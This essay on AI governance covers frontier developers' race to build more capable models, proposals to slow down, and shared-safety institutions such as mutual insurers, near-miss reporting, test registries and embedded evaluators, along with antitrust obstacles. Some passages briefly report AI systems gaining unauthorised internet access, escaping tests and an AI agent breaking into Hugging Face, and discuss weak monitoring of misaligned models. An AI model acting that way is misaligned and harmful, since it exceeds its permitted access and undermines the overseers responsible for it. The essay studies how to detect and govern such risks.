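Before the warning, the developer does better by racing, whatever its competitor does. After the warning, winning looks less attractive because the developer might not be able to control the resulting model. It now prefers to slow down if its competitor does too (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), but still prefers to race if its competitor races (1 instead of 0). Sharing information about failures can therefore make both developers willing to slow down, but each still needs proof that the other is doing so.

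### What AI leaders said about slowing down

Many people in the industry said in 2026 that they were in this position. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement did not call for a pause. Its central point, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies.

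In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed its general direction. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz, who reported all this, doubted whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

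Amodei does not want to stop training models. He wants developers to take enough time to make each one safe, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

- **Evaluators inside each company.** Independent experts would have much the same access as employees, and would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.
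- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help because some of this is "legally challenging".
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments**, as far as this is possible.

The first step could supply the missing proof, because an evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without revealing how its model worked, much as NASA's analysts pass on a hazard without naming the pilot. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting evaluators.

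Karpf objects that Anthropic is proposing to slow everyone down while it is in the lead. If all developers slow down equally, it stays ahead. Similarly, one study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Musk and Altman backed Amodei although Anthropic was ahead of them, which is some evidence that they did not see his plan as a way to keep Anthropic ahead. But a company that is behind may also welcome anything that slows the leader.

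David Sacks, who has worked on AI for President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competition. His challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but it can't show whether their plan would work, because their whole argument is that slowing down alone would only let someone else take the lead.

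According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the White House accord later that month covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could help outsiders check compliance with a limit on pace, but they don't set one. In November Amodei called for legislation that would include "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. By early December he was proposing a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks again called this regulatory capture.

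Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, arguing that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down more. This limit applies to the total delay, so repeated pauses would use up the lead. If the American lead were six months and each pause delayed progress by its full length, three pauses of 60 days or two of 90 would exhaust it, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts.

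## Proposals for sharing institutions in AI

Frontier AI developers can exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. But they have no insurer that spreads one company's losses among the others, no outside body that collects reports of near misses from their staff, and no registry that lists safety tests in advance. Most proposals to fill these gaps copy an institution from an older industry.

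| Proposal | Closest precedent | What might make developers take part |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | NEIL, the nuclear utilities' insurer | A law that requires them to insure against catastrophes |
| Custodian for staff reports | NASA's system for pilots | Legal protection for the staff who report |
| Information-sharing centre | Cybersecurity centres | Warnings from other members and the government |
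| Public register of tests | Clinical trial registries | Customers or regulators that reject unregistered tests |
| Evaluators inside companies | INPO's visiting teams and the NRC's inspectors | Public pressure so far, and perhaps a law |

### A mutual insurer

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that lawsuits cannot do this, because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without experts finding out what went wrong. In nuclear power, INPO inspects the plants and the insurer NEIL reads its findings, whereas the AI insurer would both inspect companies and insure them.

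Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains how insurance can either increase or reduce harm. A company whose insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has a reason to prevent it, and can inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts lower the risk more than moral hazard raises it. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because companies face little market penalty for those risks.

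Companies may also ignore damage they could not afford to pay for. Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of damage, but the developer has only $50 billion to lose. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $500 million a year to the public but only $50 million to the developer, so the developer does not take the precaution. If five such developers had to pay for one another's accidents, they would have $250 billion to lose between them, and the precaution would be worth $250 million a year to the group. The other four would then have good reason to require the precaution as a condition of covering the developer.

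Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a liability rule that would tie AI developers' finances together. This would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete. The Price-Anderson Act already imposes a similar rule on American reactor owners, who must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on that law to propose compulsory private insurance for AI developers, an industry pool for routine losses, and government backing for the largest losses.

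Trout doubts that a mutual would form without government intervention. He wants a law that makes the major developers insure against catastrophes and bars them from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned entirely by the company it insures. NEIL's history supports him, since federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance. Shipping is another precedent. Afroze (2026) reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that 12 mutual clubs insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against third-party claims. Shipowners compete for cargo, so competition alone need not prevent a mutual. Afroze would make membership of AI pools compulsory too, although her pools are for companies that sell or use AI in fields such as hiring and health care.

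The main objection is that AI catastrophes are too new to price and too large to insure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) raises both problems and suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in advance, earn a high return in ordinary years and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. The article assumes that five developers would each pay $10 million a year and that investors would want an annual return of 10% to 14%, which would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Amodei's botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, of which the bonds would cover less than 1%.

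A mutual insurer could not pay for it either. The shipping clubs can pay up to about $9 billion for a single claim, and an AI mutual would have far fewer members to share the cost. An insurer also has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay, so a small mutual would have little more incentive than its members to prevent the largest losses.

A new risk is a smaller problem for a mutual than for an ordinary insurer, because a mutual that charges too little can ask its members for more money later. The first shipping club, for example, opened in 1855 without enough data to set fair prices. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and thinks it should make them price severe AI risks too. The resulting prices would be rough, but they could show which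 developer was the riskiest.

Commercial insurers seem unlikely to do this unprompted. Afroze notes that W.R. Berkley, AIG and Great American have moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government measures to build a stronger market.

The mutual's three proposers have a financial interest in AI insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need. Trout also works there, but he states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished his research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

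If the law required developers to buy insurance, a mutual insurer would probably inspect its members seriously, because they would be paying for one another's mistakes. But NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual, relies on INPO's inspectors, and the NRC can close a plant that ignores them. An AI mutual would have to develop its own expertise, and the heaviest penalty it could impose would be withdrawing cover, which would matter little unless developers needed insurance to operate.

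### A custodian for near-miss reports

In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation. A body modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system would go further by accepting reports of small failures as well as grave dangers, questioning the person who sent each one, removing identifying details, and warning every developer that might have the same problem.

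AI researchers have no licence to lose, so a waiver like the FAA's would not help them. They are more likely to fear being fired, losing company shares or being sued for revealing confidential information. The airlines' own reporting programmes are a better guide to the protection staff would need, because there the employer also promises not to punish them. But American Airlines' programme lapsed during a dispute between managers and pilots, so a law would protect staff more reliably than a company's promise. California already protects some AI staff who report catastrophic dangers, but many near misses would not qualify.

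It would also be harder to hide who had sent a report. A report of a misread chart at a busy airport could have come from any of thousands of airline pilots, but a report that a new model escaped from a particular kind of test might point to a team of five. The custodian could protect the team and the company's secrets by publishing only general warnings, though other developers would learn less from them.

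A general warning might have been enough in May 2026. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the unauthorised internet access could have told a custodian. The custodian could then have advised every developer to check its test environments, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. But nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed its own incidents at the time, so staff could not have reported them. Airlines solved this problem with flight recorders, and AI developers would need software to search their test records.

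A non-profit like MITRE, which holds the airlines' safety data, would be a better custodian than the US Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models in June. Pilots would not report their own mistakes to the FAA, and AI staff would probably be just as wary of an agency that could act against their employer.

### An information-sharing centre

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. A presidential directive encouraged industries to set up these centres in 1998, and banks opened theirs the following year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI version, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

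*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) reports the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, gathered through interviews and a workshop. Participants ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The group was small, and several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which ran the tests behind some of the 2026 incidents and helped design the interviews and workshop. However, Irregular has more to gain from some of the other priorities, such as standards for the security testing it sells.

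Companies would join mainly to receive warnings, including secret intelligence that only the government has. A centre could also reach developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI, and companies that host AI models. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had broken into its systems, a centre could have sent technical traces of the attack to every developer and asked each to check for a match. OpenAI took about three more days to find the match itself.

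Gordon and colleagues noted that early cybersecurity groups shared little information. AI developers would probably say more about attackers than about their own mistakes. Forum members already exchange jailbreaks and evidence of copied models, so a centre would add the most if it covered failures in the developers' own tests. Those failures are what companies will be least willing to discuss with a government agency present.

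### A public register of tests

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models in 2023. That October a US executive order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither was much like a clinical trial registry, which is valuable because it makes companies commit publicly before they know the result.

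For AI, a developer would register a safety test before running it. The entry would state what ability the test measured, how the developer would score it and what result would count as dangerous. The developer would later post the result, whatever it was.

Registering tests in advance would prevent a developer from running many tests and publishing only the most reassuring result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe in any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance that the model looks safe in at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who sees only that result will be misled unless they can also see that the developer registered five tests, which would lead them to ask about the other four.

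AI developers publish their own system cards, so no journal editor can refuse to publish results from unregistered tests. Large customers, especially governments, could enforce registration instead by refusing to buy a model unless its developer had registered the tests used to justify its release. Without such a requirement, the register would probably fill slowly and with vague entries, as the American trial registry did before 2005. Even with one, developers might post results late, as many trial sponsors do.

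Developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, so registering every experiment would be impractical. The register should cover only tests that support a decision to release a model or use it inside the company. Because entries could reveal that a new model was nearly ready, a "lockbox" like the one for unapproved medical devices would keep them private until the model is released.

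A public register of training runs would be riskier than a public register of tests, because it would reveal each company's pace to its competitors. If developers ever agreed to a limit, a custodian could check that training runs complied without showing the runs to competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

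OpenAI followed in November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Both companies volunteered, so either could presumably end the arrangement when its agreements expire.

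METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, published on 20 October, shows what outsiders can learn from private material. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version could tell. METR published this criticism, whereas INPO would have kept it private, as it did with its first warnings about Peach Bottom.

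Access does not guarantee that inspectors will find a problem or that anyone will fix it. The NRC had inspectors based at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance to make clear how far the public can rely on an audit. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more private information and examine the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception.

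This limits how well evaluators could verify an agreement to slow down. They could confirm that a company had paused the training runs it had told them about, but they could not yet confirm that it had no others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, which would make a large run harder to hide. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could check whether each was keeping to an agreement between them.

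An auditor that depends on a developer for money or access may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Their group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as Trout and Dattani, so some stand to benefit if auditing grows. Dattani also sits on METR's board, and an insurer that relied on METR's findings would have to account for that connection.

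Congress is considering several ways to make outside checks compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, which would report to federal officials. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judged them. It prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. It cites American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates car safety.

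Government examiners would avoid the problem of payment. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place them inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Unlike METR, government examiners could back their findings with legal penalties, but company staff might be less frank with them.

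### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. For information exchanges, which normally fall under this rule, courts consider what the companies exchanged, how recent it was and how few competitors the market has.

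| What developers do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak or a faulty test environment | Low |
| Write a common safety standard that each may exceed | Usually low, but higher if it shuts out smaller companies |
| Exchange release dates or training schedules | High, because they could use these to coordinate |
| Agree to delay new models | Very high |
| Ask the government to limit everyone | Very low, because the law protects lobbying |
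| Slow down independently | Very low |

Unlike a warning about a hazard, an agreement to slow down takes away each company's freedom to decide how to respond, and it restricts what AI developers compete on most. The US government objected to something similar in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled by accepting a ban on such cooperation.

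AI developers would reply that their delay was meant to protect the public, but this may not be a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that this ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

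On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down independently or asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough. But the case gives the companies' lawyers another reason to keep executives from discussing pace with competitors.

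Some legal protection already exists:

- **Research ventures.** Companies that notify the government of a joint research or standards project face the rule of reason and, if they lose a lawsuit, usually pay only the actual damages instead of three times as much.
- **Cyber threats.** A 2015 law protects companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, although Congress let it lapse for six weeks in 2025 before extending it temporarily.
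- **National defence.** Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims.
- **Advance opinions.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

The first two cover much of what an information-sharing centre would do, but neither was written for an agreement to hold back new models. The third might cover such an agreement if the president wanted it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

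Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

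Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that this was his personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

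Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about hazards, where the law is already fairly permissive. It would help less with an agreement to slow down, because the agencies cannot promise how a court will rule.

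A government limit would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.
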